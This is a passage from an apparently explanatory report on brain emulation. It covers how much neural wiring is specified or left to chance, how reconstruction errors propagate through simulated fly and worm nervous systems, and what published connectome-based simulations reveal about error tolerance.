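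A mushroom body doesn't need one particular arrangement of these inputs. Because the mixing is random, different smells activate different sets of Kenyon cells, and the fly can learn what each set means. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that the mushroom body's output neurons respond similarly in different flies, even without learning, because each one pools input from many Kenyon cells.

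Some Kenyon cells receive visual input, and these also sample at random, but from a limited pool. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that only 469 of the 7,851 visual projection neurons in the FlyWire map supply a main class of these cells, directly or through other neurons. Development seems to fix the pool quite precisely and leave each cell's inputs from that pool to chance. A builder could imitate this by drawing new inputs for each Kenyon cell at random from the correct pool.

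Redrawing the inputs to a fly's Kenyon cells at random would erase what the fly had learned. Suppose a smell activates 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, and training has weakened the synapses from those 100 onto an output neuron that makes the fly approach. If a model keeps the trained synapses but redraws the cells' inputs, the smell will activate a different 100 cells. On average, only five of them will belong to the original set, so the modelled fly will approach a smell that the real one had learned to avoid. A copy of an individual may therefore have to reproduce exactly the wiring that development leaves to chance.

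### Does the cortex wire up by chance overlap?

The cortex has too many synapses for genes to specify one by one, and its axons and dendrites are densely tangled. Its neurons may connect where their branches happen to meet. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* traces this idea to Peters and Feldman, who studied axons in the rat visual cortex that come from the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals. They proposed that the number of synapses between two neurons is proportional to how much the axon of one overlaps the dendrites of the other. Later researchers called this Peters' rule. According to *Mechanisms Underlying Target Selectivity for Cell Types and Subcellular Domains*, Peters' original claim was about average overlap between cell types, which is much weaker than a claim about individual pairs.

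If overlap between neurons determined their individual connections, an emulation project could save a great deal of money by recording the neurons' shapes and calculating the synapses instead of imaging each one.

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent cortex in detail, provided the best-known evidence for chance overlap. In *Statistical connectivity provides a sufficient foundation for specific functional connectivity*, Hill, Wang and colleagues (2012) reconstructed 298 neurons from the cortex of young rats. They placed these neurons and computer-generated variants of them at random in a model column of cortex, each in its proper layer. The original cells came from different animals, so they could not have grown towards each other. The researchers then compared where branches touched in the model with where synapses appeared to be in 90 real connections. The two distributions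 overlapped by 74% on average, ranging from 49% to 95%.

The comparison tested where synapses sit on the branches, but not whether overlap predicts which cells connect. Hill and colleagues also listed exceptions. For example, the axons of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, pass close to the cell bodies of other pyramidal cells but don't usually form synapses there.

Evidence from electron microscopy counts against the stronger claim. Kasthuri and colleagues (2015) fully reconstructed a tiny piece of mouse cortex, followed its excitatory axons past nearby dendrites, and found that closeness did not predict synapses. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* used a model of the cortex to fit a probabilistic version of Peters' rule to measured connection rates. The best fit had a synapse in only about 30%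 of the places where an axon and a dendrite shared a cube one micrometre wide.

Blue Brain gave up the simplest version of the rule. In its reconstruction, an axon had about 4.7 potential synapses per micrometre but needed only 0.2, about one in 24. *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* reports that picking synapses at random from the potential ones could not account for the numbers of synapses. The project's later models tend to keep or discard all the potential synapses between two cells together.

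### What the overlap of branches leaves undecided

The MICrONS project produced a much larger data set from the visual cortex of one mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, along with recordings from about 75,000 neurons in the same animal. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test Peters' rule directly. For each of 148 excitatory neurons, they compared the cells it connected to with cells whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon but received no synapse from it. If overlap alone determined connections, both groups' responses to videos should have been equally similar to the neuron's own.

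The cells an axon formed synapses with had responses more similar to those of the axon's own neuron than did the cells it passed close to without connecting. These near misses, in turn, had more similar responses than cells in the same region that the axon never approached. An axon's route therefore accounts for part of the selectivity, and some further process determines which cells along the route it connects to. Ding and colleagues also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Similarity in visual field location predicted how far an axon and a dendrite ran side by side, but in general only similarity in preferred features predicted whether they formed synapses.

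This rule is much too weak to reconstruct individual connections. The correlation between the similarity of two connected neurons and the size of their synapse was only 0.032. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found the same preference for similar partners among 706 connected pairs, but those pairs came from the same MICrONS mouse, so the finding isn't independent confirmation. The preference may come from learning, in which case a gene-based template would not contain it. Ding and colleagues consider it consistent with a process that strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together.

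Inhibitory neurons are selective in other ways. In *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024) sorted these neurons into four groups by their targets. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) checked whether a Blue Brain model of 4.2 million neurons reproduced these groups from the shapes and positions of cells. It did for neurons that inhibit dendrites far from the cell body. To match the data for neurons that inhibit the area around the cell body, the researchers had to remove 97% of the contacts elsewhere. For those that inhibit other inhibitory neurons, they had to remove 96.5% of the contacts with other cells.

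After that step, the neurons that target cell bodies still had three times as many contacts as they needed, so they could change partners and still target cell bodies. The neurons that target other inhibitory cells had no surplus. A builder could therefore vary individual partners more freely in the first group than in the second, at least as far as the choice of targets goes.

Reimann and colleagues found no sign that excitatory neurons needed extra targeting rules. This finding and the MICrONS result can both hold, despite their apparent conflict, because Reimann's team tested the kinds of places where synapses form, while Ding's team compared individual cells by what they respond to. Chance overlap can explain why a pyramidal cell's synapses end up on certain parts of other cells without explaining why the cell connects to one neighbour instead of another.

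Even a complete list of which neurons connect to which can miss selectivity. Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, studied a common class of inhibitory neuron whose connections to nearby pyramidal cells had seemed dense and unstructured. They found precision in the synaptic weights, with these neurons most strongly inhibiting the pyramidal cells that strongly excite them and share their visual preferences.

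### When development goes wrong

Mutations that disrupt development show which kinds of wiring an animal can do without. Reeler mice lack a protein that helps young neurons reach their places in the brain, so cells of the cortex end up at the wrong depths and its normal layers are missing. The mice walk unsteadily, largely because the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, is small and malformed. But Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues (2015) found that the visual cortex still contained an orderly map of the visual field. The mice had normal basic vision and learned a visual task as well as their healthy littermates, though they were worse at telling orientations apart.

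This is better evidence that cortical cells can function in the wrong place than that they can function with the wrong partners. If the displaced cells still connected to many of their usual partners, their wiring may have changed much less than their positions. The finding may also not apply to humans, since people who lack the same protein have severe intellectual disabilities.

The receptor EphA4 normally keeps certain excitatory axons in the mouse spinal cord on their own side of the body. In mice without it, some of these axons cross the midline. The hind legs still move rhythmically, but together instead of alternately, so the mouse hops like a rabbit. Kullander and colleagues (2003) restored the alternation in isolated spinal cords with a drug that strengthened inhibition. The misplaced axons were still there, so a change in synaptic strength had compensated for a wiring error.

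Jen and colleagues (2004) traced a rare inherited condition to mutations in both copies of the gene ROBO3, which cause axons in the hindbrain to fail to cross the midline. People with the condition can look up and down but cannot move their eyes from side to side, and their spines curve progressively from childhood. The main pathways for voluntary movement and touch also fail to cross, so each side of the brain serves its own side of the body instead of the opposite one. Even so, movement and sensation are usually close to normal.

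The same kind of error therefore abolishes sideways eye movements but leaves hand movements almost intact. One likely reason is that the rest of the brain can learn to use an uncrossed pathway for the hand, while the eye-movement circuit has no substitute for its missing connections. The brain would not have adapted in this way to an error introduced during reconstruction. If software sent the movement pathways to the wrong side in a model of an ordinary adult, an attempt to move the right hand would move the left.

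### Learning regions and innate regions

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, has proposed a division of the brain that would fit this pattern. He thinks the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum mainly run large-scale learning algorithms, while the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger and other basic drives, contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Genes would have to specify these circuits fairly closely, whereas a map of the cortex would mostly record what the animal had learned.

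The diversity of cell types gives this view some support. Yao and colleagues (2023) compiled a molecular atlas of the whole mouse brain and found more types of neuron in its lower parts, including the hypothalamus and hindbrain, than in upper parts such as the cortex. Many separate circuits would plausibly need many genetic labels, while a learning system could repeat a few cell types many times. But the number of cell types doesn't directly measure how exactly those cells are wired.

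Critics can reply that the cortex is far from random even before much learning. Zador points out that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, and that rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. The animals learn particular faces and places from experience, using circuits that are already there. Jézéquel, Condomitti and colleagues found that two kinds of pyramidal cell in the same layer of mouse cortex use different genetic programmes to shape the inhibition they receive (*Cadherins orchestrate specific patterns of perisomatic inhibition onto distinct pyramidal cell populations*, 2025).

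These findings show that the cortex starts with some structure, but its individual connections could still depend mostly on chance and learning. The mushroom body has both kinds of wiring, since its cell types and pool of inputs are fixed but each cell connects to a random selection of those inputs. Byrnes's division is therefore most useful as a guess about where a species template would save the most scanning, but it doesn't show that builders can copy the cortex carelessly.

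### What to copy, fill in or regrow

The table applies this evidence to two of the aims from the first section: a working brain of the species, and a copy of an individual with its memories. The entries for mammals are more speculative than those for flies.

| Wiring | Working brain of the species | Copy of an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Motion detection in the fly and the retina | Fill in from a template that specifies cells and, in the retina, branches | Mostly the same template, checked against the scan |
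| Receptor neurons to projection neurons | Fill in by type | Fill in by type, with the individual's number of cells |
| Projection neurons to Kenyon cells | Regrow by drawing from the correct pool | Copy exactly, along with the learned output synapses |
| Local wiring of the cortex | Regrow by overlap and targeting rules, then train | Copy partners and strengths |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Fill in from a template, once one exists | Template plus any differences the scan reveals |

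Regrowing the cortex would not by itself produce an adult brain. Like the shuffled artificial network, a cortex with roughly the right wiring statistics might learn quickly but do very little at first. The builder would also need the brain's learning rules and a realistic course of experience.

A template could also help to repair a scan. If one column of a fly's visual system lacks a connection that all its neighbours have, the most likely explanation may be a tracing error, and the builder can restore the connection. But if the difference is real, like the missing visual neuron in the male fly described earlier, the repair would erase it and could disrupt a circuit that had adjusted to it during growth.

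## What happens to a simulated brain when some of its wiring is wrong?

Even an excellent wiring map of a fly-sized brain will contain many mistakes. A project can tolerate them if their effects mostly cancel, but even a low error rate could ruin the model if each mistake disturbs the neurons downstream and those disturb others in turn. Some arithmetic shows when to expect each outcome.

### When lost synapses average out

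Suppose a neuron receives K inputs of equal strength w, and the software misses each one with probability p, independently of the others. The neuron's full input is Kw. On average a fraction 1 − p of the inputs survives, so the expected input in the model is (1 − p)Kw. The number of survivors has a binomial distribution with variance Kp(1 − p), which gives the summed input a standard deviation of w√(Kp(1 − p)). Dividing this by the expected input gives the relative spread:

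√(p / ((1 − p)K))

If the software misses 10% of the inputs, a neuron with 1,000 inputs loses about 10% of its input, give or take about 1%. A neuron with ten inputs also loses 10% on average, but the spread is 10.5%.

A builder who knows p, the fraction of synapses missing, can correct the average loss by making every remaining synapse 1/(1 − p) times as strong. Random variation between neurons remains, but relative to a neuron's total input it shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of incoming synapses. A fly neuron has about 360 incoming synapses on average and a human neuron has one or two thousand, so in this respect a human brain should be easier to copy than a fly's.

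The invented animal from the first section shows how much K matters. Its touch neuron T makes nine synapses on the motor neuron M, which fires when it receives eight units. If the software has a 10% chance of missing each synapse, T loses two or more in 23% of models, and those animals never jump when touched. Strengthening the remaining synapses to make up for the average loss doesn't help, because seven of them still deliver only 7.8 units. Suppose instead that T has 900 synapses and M needs 800 units. With the same strengthening, M needs only 720 surviving synapses. On average 810 survive, with a standard deviation of nine, so failure is practically impossible.

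### When errors do not average out

Real inputs differ in strength, but the formula still works if K is replaced by an effective number of inputs, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the strength of each input. Suppose one input supplies half of a neuron's drive and 999 weak ones share the other half. The effective number is then about four, and a 10% chance of losing each input produces a spread of 17%. Most of a fly's synapses belong to a minority of strong connections, so its neurons have fewer effective inputs than their synapse counts suggest.

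Losing scattered synapses from a strong connection does little harm, since the rest of the connection survives. Split errors, which cut a branch off its neuron in the map, are worse because they remove many synapses together. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses spread evenly over ten branches, and the software loses each branch with a probability of 10%, the map lacks 10% of the synapses on average, just as it would if each synapse were lost independently with the same probability. But the standard deviation of the number that remain is 10.5% of the mean instead of 1%, because the losses affect ten branches independently rather than 1,000 synapses.

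Merge errors add signals that don't belong, and no uniform correction can remove them. A neuron that pools many inputs can't average these signals away if several of its inputs come from the merged cell or from cells the merged cell excites, because those inputs will all be wrong at the same moments.

Wiring errors can also be biased toward one type of synapse, and a small difference between the error rates for excitatory and inhibitory synapses can matter more than the overall rate. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active excitatory synapses and 900 active inhibitory ones, each changing the input by one unit, for a net input of 100. If the map lacks 10% of both, the net input falls to 90, which a builder can correct. If it lacks 10% of the excitatory synapses and 15% of the inhibitory ones, the net input rises to 135. If it lacks 10% of the excitatory synapses and none of the inhibitory ones,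 the net input falls to zero.

Feedback can enlarge an error or suppress it. In a group of neurons that excite one another, each unit of activity might produce g further units. With a steady outside input I, the activity settles at I / (1 − g). If g is 0.9, the group amplifies its input tenfold. Losing 10% of the synapses within the group lowers g to 0.81 and the amplification to about 5.3, so a 10% error nearly halves the response. If false synapses instead raise g by just over 11%, it exceeds one and the activity grows until something else stops it.

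With inhibitory feedback, the activity settles at I / (1 + g). If the input I is 10 and the feedback strength g is 9, the activity is 1 unit. Losing 10% of both the incoming and the feedback synapses reduces it to 9 / 9.1, or 0.99 units, so the circuit corrects almost all of the error. A brain contains both kinds of loop, and the percentage of wrong synapses doesn't show which kind the errors are in.

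### Why exact spike times cannot be the standard

Chaos can make a model drift away from its original even without wiring errors. Suppose a neuron in the model fires one extra spike. Most cells that receive it are too far from their thresholds to respond, but a few may fire when they otherwise would not have. If each extra spike causes fewer than one further extra spike on average, the disturbance dies out. If it causes two, there are about a thousand after ten rounds, and the model's pattern of spikes soon becomes very different from the original's.

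Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran simulations with the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of rat cortex. Real synapses release neurotransmitter somewhat at random, and including this randomness made the simulations diverge rapidly. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) argued from experiments on living rats that the cortex is so sensitive to small disturbances that it probably relies mainly on firing rates rather than exact spike times.

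A perfectly wired copy would therefore fail a test that required the same spikes at the same times, and so would the original cortex if someone could restart it from the same state.

A spiking network can preserve information even when its exact spike times change. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that infers which causes produced its input. Weak noise shifted its spikes noticeably but left its accuracy almost unchanged. With noise 30 times stronger, its activity looked very different, yet its errors increased only modestly. This result comes from one network doing one task, so it shows that such robustness is possible but doesn't establish that it exists throughout the brain.

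Timing still matters in some places. Nolte and colleagues found that even weak input from the thalamus could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. Over 70% of the spikes came in brief periods, lasting milliseconds, after a whisker touched something. The responses often varied from touch to touch as little as theoretically possible. A model of layer 4 with the right average firing rates would still be wrong if it spread its spikes evenly over time.

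A fairer standard is to compare the statistics of many runs, including how reliably and how soon a neuron fires after a stimulus. Averaging the runs also separates the effects of wiring errors from those of chaos, because it shrinks the random differences between runs but not the shift caused by a missing connection.

Small disturbances can even affect behaviour, as in the single-neuron stimulation mentioned in the first section. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes model networks that are both stable and sensitive to small disturbances when neurons with many inputs tend to have few outputs. A false merge would work against this pattern, since it gives one cell the inputs and outputs of two.

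### A whole fly brain with simple neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation, built from the FlyWire map, of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, and its sign comes from the neurotransmitter that software predicts for the sending neuron. Every neuron is silent until something excites it.

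The researchers fitted only one parameter, the constant that sets the effect of one synapse. Their equations imply that one spike through one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, whereas the neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. Reaching that threshold takes about 160 synapses active at once, or fewer active repeatedly, so a single missing synapse will rarely matter in this model.

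Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and measured the response of MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. With the real wiring, MN9 responded in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one of 100. The test somewhat favoured the real wiring, because the researchers had chosen the fitted constant to make MN9 respond strongly to this stimulus. And because they shuffled every strength, the test doesn't show how many can be wrong before the response fails.

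The experiments on living flies are more informative. The researchers bred flies in which light activates chosen neurons, and tested 106 cell types. In the model, activating 11 of these types made MN9 fire, and ten of those 11 made living flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, although always guessing "no extension" would have been right for 92. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were consistent with experiments. Without this screen, in which most of the correct answers were "no", the figure is 84%.

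Shiu and colleagues also checked how far some deliberate errors lowered the score of 91%:

| Change to the model | Predictions consistent with experiments |
|---|---|
| All synapses 30% weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition weakened relative to excitation | 88% |
| Inhibition strengthened relative to excitation | 89% |

For the first two changes, the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which an error shared by all synapses is easy to correct. But weakening the synapses made the water-sensing neurons much less able to activate MN9, a partial loss of one function that the overall score did not reflect.

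The last two rows, in which the researchers changed the ratio of inhibition to excitation by 50%, may make errors in inhibition look less harmful than they are. Neurons in this model are silent at rest and cannot become any quieter, so inhibition has no effect unless something is already exciting the cell. Real neurons are often active at rest, so inhibition can quiet them even then.

Confusing excitation with inhibition did more specific damage. About 24% of the fly's neurons probably use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons in flies, and the model treats it as inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. In the test of 106 cell types, the rate of false alarms rose from 1% to 16%. Many other predictions still held, so a builder who looked only at the response to sugar could easily miss the mistake.

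Silencing single neurons in the model generally did the most harm when the sugar signal was weak, because a stronger signal could reach MN9 by other routes. A project that tests its emulation only with strong stimuli will therefore overestimate how many errors the emulation can tolerate.

The model's circuit for cleaning the antennae also shows how a few connections can decide an outcome. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, the first group strongly activates aBN1 but the second does not, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three in the model lets the group activate aBN1. A model built from a map that lacked the three neurons' outputs would therefore wrongly show the second group activating aBN1, even if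 the map had the direct connection right.

### Do errors stay local?

Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. Wiring errors among the other 99.6% would not have changed this response unless they connected a silent neuron to the active ones. The model could therefore reproduce feeding despite many errors in the rest of the map, so its success at feeding is no evidence that the rest is accurate enough.

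*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect the effects of wiring errors to stay local. They analysed the dynamics that the fly's wiring would produce and found that these were best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons. Stimulating one group had little effect outside it. Although short chains of connections link almost any two neurons in the fly brain, these chains evidently need not carry strong signals.

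Pospisil and colleagues note that only experiments that disturb real neurons can determine how well signals spread across the whole brain. A false merge could also join two groups of neurons that are independent in the real fly, so the result is more reassuring about missing synapses than about merges.

### Withholding parts of the wiring from a visual system

Researchers can find out which parts of a wiring diagram matter by building models that lack some of them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for a fly's motion-detection circuits in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections and synapse counts from the connectome, and the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) mostly from data on gene activity.

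That left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each cell type responds. The researchers set these by training the model to estimate motion in scenes from a computer-animated film. They trained it without recordings of neural activity, so they could later compare its neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

Taken together, 50 trained versions of the model correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness. They also correctly predicted the preferred directions of the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's main motion detectors.

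The researchers built the wiring in these models by combining partial maps from two data sets and repeating one average pattern across the whole visual field. No real fly has exactly this wiring, but the model still predicted the responses of real flies' neurons. This supports using a template for circuits as regular as these, though not for less regular parts of the brain.

Lappalainen and colleagues then trained further sets of 50 models with less information. Models with the correct signs could still predict whether a cell prefers light or darkness. To predict that T4 and T5 respond selectively to some direction of motion, models also needed the connections between individual cells, but not their synapse counts. Without the counts, the models did not reliably predict which direction each cell prefers. Untrained models with the full wiring and random values for the unknowns predicted light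 and dark preferences well but motion responses poorly.

The tolerance for errors in synapse counts therefore depends on what the builder wants to predict. However, these models lacked information rather than having false information, and training could fill the gap with any values that helped them detect motion. An ordinary emulation has no such training to compensate for a wrong synapse count, and a false merge would give it connections that the fly doesn't have.

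Training can also produce a model that does its task well even though some of its cells respond wrongly, so a good task score doesn't rule out such mistakes. In real flies, T4c cells prefer upward motion. Among the 50 models with the full wiring, these cells preferred upward motion in some models (average error on the motion task 5.297), preferred downward motion in others (5.316), and had no preference in the rest (5.357). The average error was only 0.4% higher in models whose cells preferred the wrong direction than in models whose cells preferred the right one.

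In a separate simulation, the researchers tested when knowing the connections is enough. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated these as the brains to copy. They then trained a second network for each, with the same connections but no information about their strengths. When the original had 10% of all possible connections, the typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in many more ways. When the second network also had noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. Even imprecise measurements of strength were therefore very useful, at least in these small networks.

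### Does the real wiring beat a scrambled version?

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) used the same visual model to test whether a fly's wiring helps a network learn. The task was to report the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring, so the real wiring appeared to help.

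However, the comparison was unfair because both networks started from values already trained on the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same untrained values, their errors were almost equal, with the random network's lower by 0.002.

The random wiring was also flawed because it changed how many connections each neuron had. Dhiman therefore made a stricter control by swapping the ends of pairs of connections, so that A to B and C to D became A to D and C to B. Each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but some of its partners changed. Five networks scrambled this way had an average error of 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the real wiring. They were also slightly less active than the real wiring, whereas the random network in the original comparison had been far more active.

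This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting shuffling experiments, including the one by Shiu and colleagues. A scrambled network can fail because its other settings no longer suit the wiring, not because the original wiring was special.

Dhiman's results do not show that a third of a fly's connections can be wrong without harm. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each network, which changed at most a third of the connections, and trained the networks for only five or ten steps. Lappalainen and colleagues needed about 250,000 steps before their models performed well on new scenes. Dhiman's networks may not have learned the task at all. If the error is an average over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual in such software, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, slightly lower than that of any of Dhiman's networks.

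Learning speed is also the wrong measure for an emulation, because a network with scrambled wiring might learn to detect motion well and still have no neuron that behaves like a fly's T4c cell.

### How many neurons can a model lose?

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested tolerance by deleting as many neurons as possible. They chose a task and protected the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons that produce the output. A search program then looked for the smallest set of other neurons that kept the loss of performance within a chosen limit. Raising the limit step by step shows how many neurons the model needs at each level of permitted error. Finally, they retested the chosen sets with new random values for the model's parameters.

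The table gives two of these frontiers. The loss runs from zero to one and measures how much worse the motor neurons' response becomes.

| Permitted loss | Neurons kept in part of the nerve cord (of 2,488) | Neurons kept in the whole nervous system (of 176,422) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,487 | 113,578 |
| 0.20 | 2,393 | 88,435 |
| 0.50 | 2,212 | 18,845 |

These are the smallest sets that the search found, and smaller ones may exist. In the model of the whole nervous system, deleting a well-chosen set of 62,844 neurons caused a loss of only 0.007, while deleting the same number at random caused an average loss of 0.727. Reconstruction errors don't fall selectively on the neurons that a model can do without, so the random figure is closer to what an emulation project would face. The comparison is still crude, since no sensible project would leave out a third of the neurons.

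In the nerve-cord model, the search did no better than random deletion. Deleting a random 1% of the neurons caused damage of about 0.05, and deleting 11% caused about 0.50, so the damage was several times the fraction of neurons deleted. However, this model treated every neuron as excitatory, which is far from true of a fly. When the researchers added inhibition, deleting 5% of the inhibitory neurons did 3.5 times as much damage as deleting 5% of the excitatory ones.

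In the version with inhibition, the search could delete all 2,416 unprotected neurons at a loss of only 0.051, because the protected neurons alone reproduced about 95% of the response. A builder who ran only this weak test might wrongly conclude that the rest of the circuit was unnecessary.

### Three neurons that a walking circuit cannot lose

Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons from a fly's nerve cord and found that a circuit of only 148 neurons still produced a walking rhythm. The circuit has one neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which connect other neurons to each other. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this circuit with 32 new sets of parameters, and the rhythm survived every time, with an average loss of 0.017.

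Removing any one of the three interneurons destroyed the rhythm in all 32 tests, with an average loss of 0.912. Removing all three was no worse. Replacing an interneuron with its counterpart of the same type from the other side of the body also destroyed the rhythm every time. Adding 73 randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

If a project lost one of these cells from this circuit, its error rate would be below 1%, but its fly could not walk. The circuit is fragile partly because Pugliese and colleagues had already removed nearly everything that might have served as a backup. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a fourth interneuron could partly replace one of the three. With this replacement, the average loss was 0.078, and the rhythm failed in one of 32 tests. When they added the fourth neuron to the intact circuit, the worst loss in any test fell from 0.332 to 0.004. Neurons that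 seem unnecessary when results are averaged can therefore protect a circuit when conditions are bad.

The set of essential neurons also depends on the task. In a further search, the researchers changed only the definition of success, from a strong average rhythm to a rhythm in enough individual motor neurons. The two solutions needed 11 interneurons in total, and shared only three of them. A builder therefore could not have used a single list of important neurons to decide where to focus most on accuracy.

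Mahdavi and colleagues also compared real networks with rewired ones, measuring whether deleting two neurons together did more harm than the two separate deletions combined. This extra harm was slightly smaller with the real wiring than with the rewired version in the all-excitatory nerve-cord model, but larger in the model of the whole nervous system. In both models, it was negligible compared with the other losses.

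That doesn't mean neurons act independently, because the researchers picked the 60 and 80 pairs at random, and most random pairs have nothing to do with the task. In the walking model, 24 random pairs showed no interaction, while two of the three essential interneurons interacted strongly. Once either was gone, losing the other did almost no further damage. A random sample of pairs would probably have missed this interaction.

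All of these figures describe simulators, not flies. The walking result is also somewhat circular, because Mahdavi and colleagues tested the small circuit in the same simulator that Pugliese and colleagues had used to find it.

### The missing error experiments

None of these experiments puts realistic tracing errors into a model. A deleted neuron resembles one that the tracers missed. Deletion is nothing like a merge, and it approximates a split poorly because a split leaves part of the neuron working.

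The most useful experiment would add split and merge errors to a well-proofread map of a whole brain. The errors should resemble those that tracing software makes, both in size and in the kinds of neuron they affect, since thin branches may break more often than thick ones. The researchers would run the damaged model at several error rates, with many different sets of errors at each rate, and compare its responses with those of the undamaged model. They should test splits and merges separately as well as together, because the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the same tolerance for both.

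Computing power is no obstacle to testing wiring errors in the fly model. Shiu and colleagues report that simulating one second of brain activity takes about five minutes on one processor thread. Testing ten error rates, with 100 damaged maps at each rate and 30 one-second runs per map, would take 2,500 hours on one thread for one stimulus, or about a day on 100 threads.

Such an experiment should include weak stimuli and several behaviours, since a strong signal for one behaviour can hide a lot of damage. It should also test each damaged model before and after retuning its overall synaptic strength. If retuning restores the lost responses, the project may only need to know its average error rate. If it doesn't, someone has to find and repair the individual wiring mistakes.

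Simulations would also need to run for longer. Those by Shiu and colleagues last one second, and their synapses never change. In an emulation that learns, a wrong connection could alter how the synapses around it change, so damage that is invisible after a second might build up over days. Learning might also repair some of the damage, as it did in the people whose movement pathways never crossed to the other side of the brain.

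## Would an exact wiring diagram be enough?

Even a map with no tracing errors might not produce a working emulation. The best test case is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet turned that wiring into a faithful emulation.

In 2011 David Dalrymple, who led a worm-simulation project called Nemaload, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes another attempt, an international collaboration that combines simulated neurons with a simulated soft body. Asterisk reports that a lack of data kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the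 whole brain in the following decade. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as still unresolved.

The worm's map is not perfect, but experiments on living worms suggest that better wiring data alone would not have solved the problem.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response.

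Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to pass than pairs linked only through other cells. Yet for a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, the researchers could conclude that stimulating one neuron had no reliable effect on the other.

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, but signals can also travel through other neurons, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They based connection strengths on the connectome, inferred signs from gene activity and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes had an R² below zero, so guessing the average measured response for every pair would have been more accurate.

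The researchers then used software to find the best strength and sign for every connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but remained poor.

Neurons also communicate without synapses, which partly explains the mismatch. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that diffuse through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

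A neuron called RID has effects that the wiring diagram misses. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, but activating it produced strong responses in three other types of neuron. These responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to those cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

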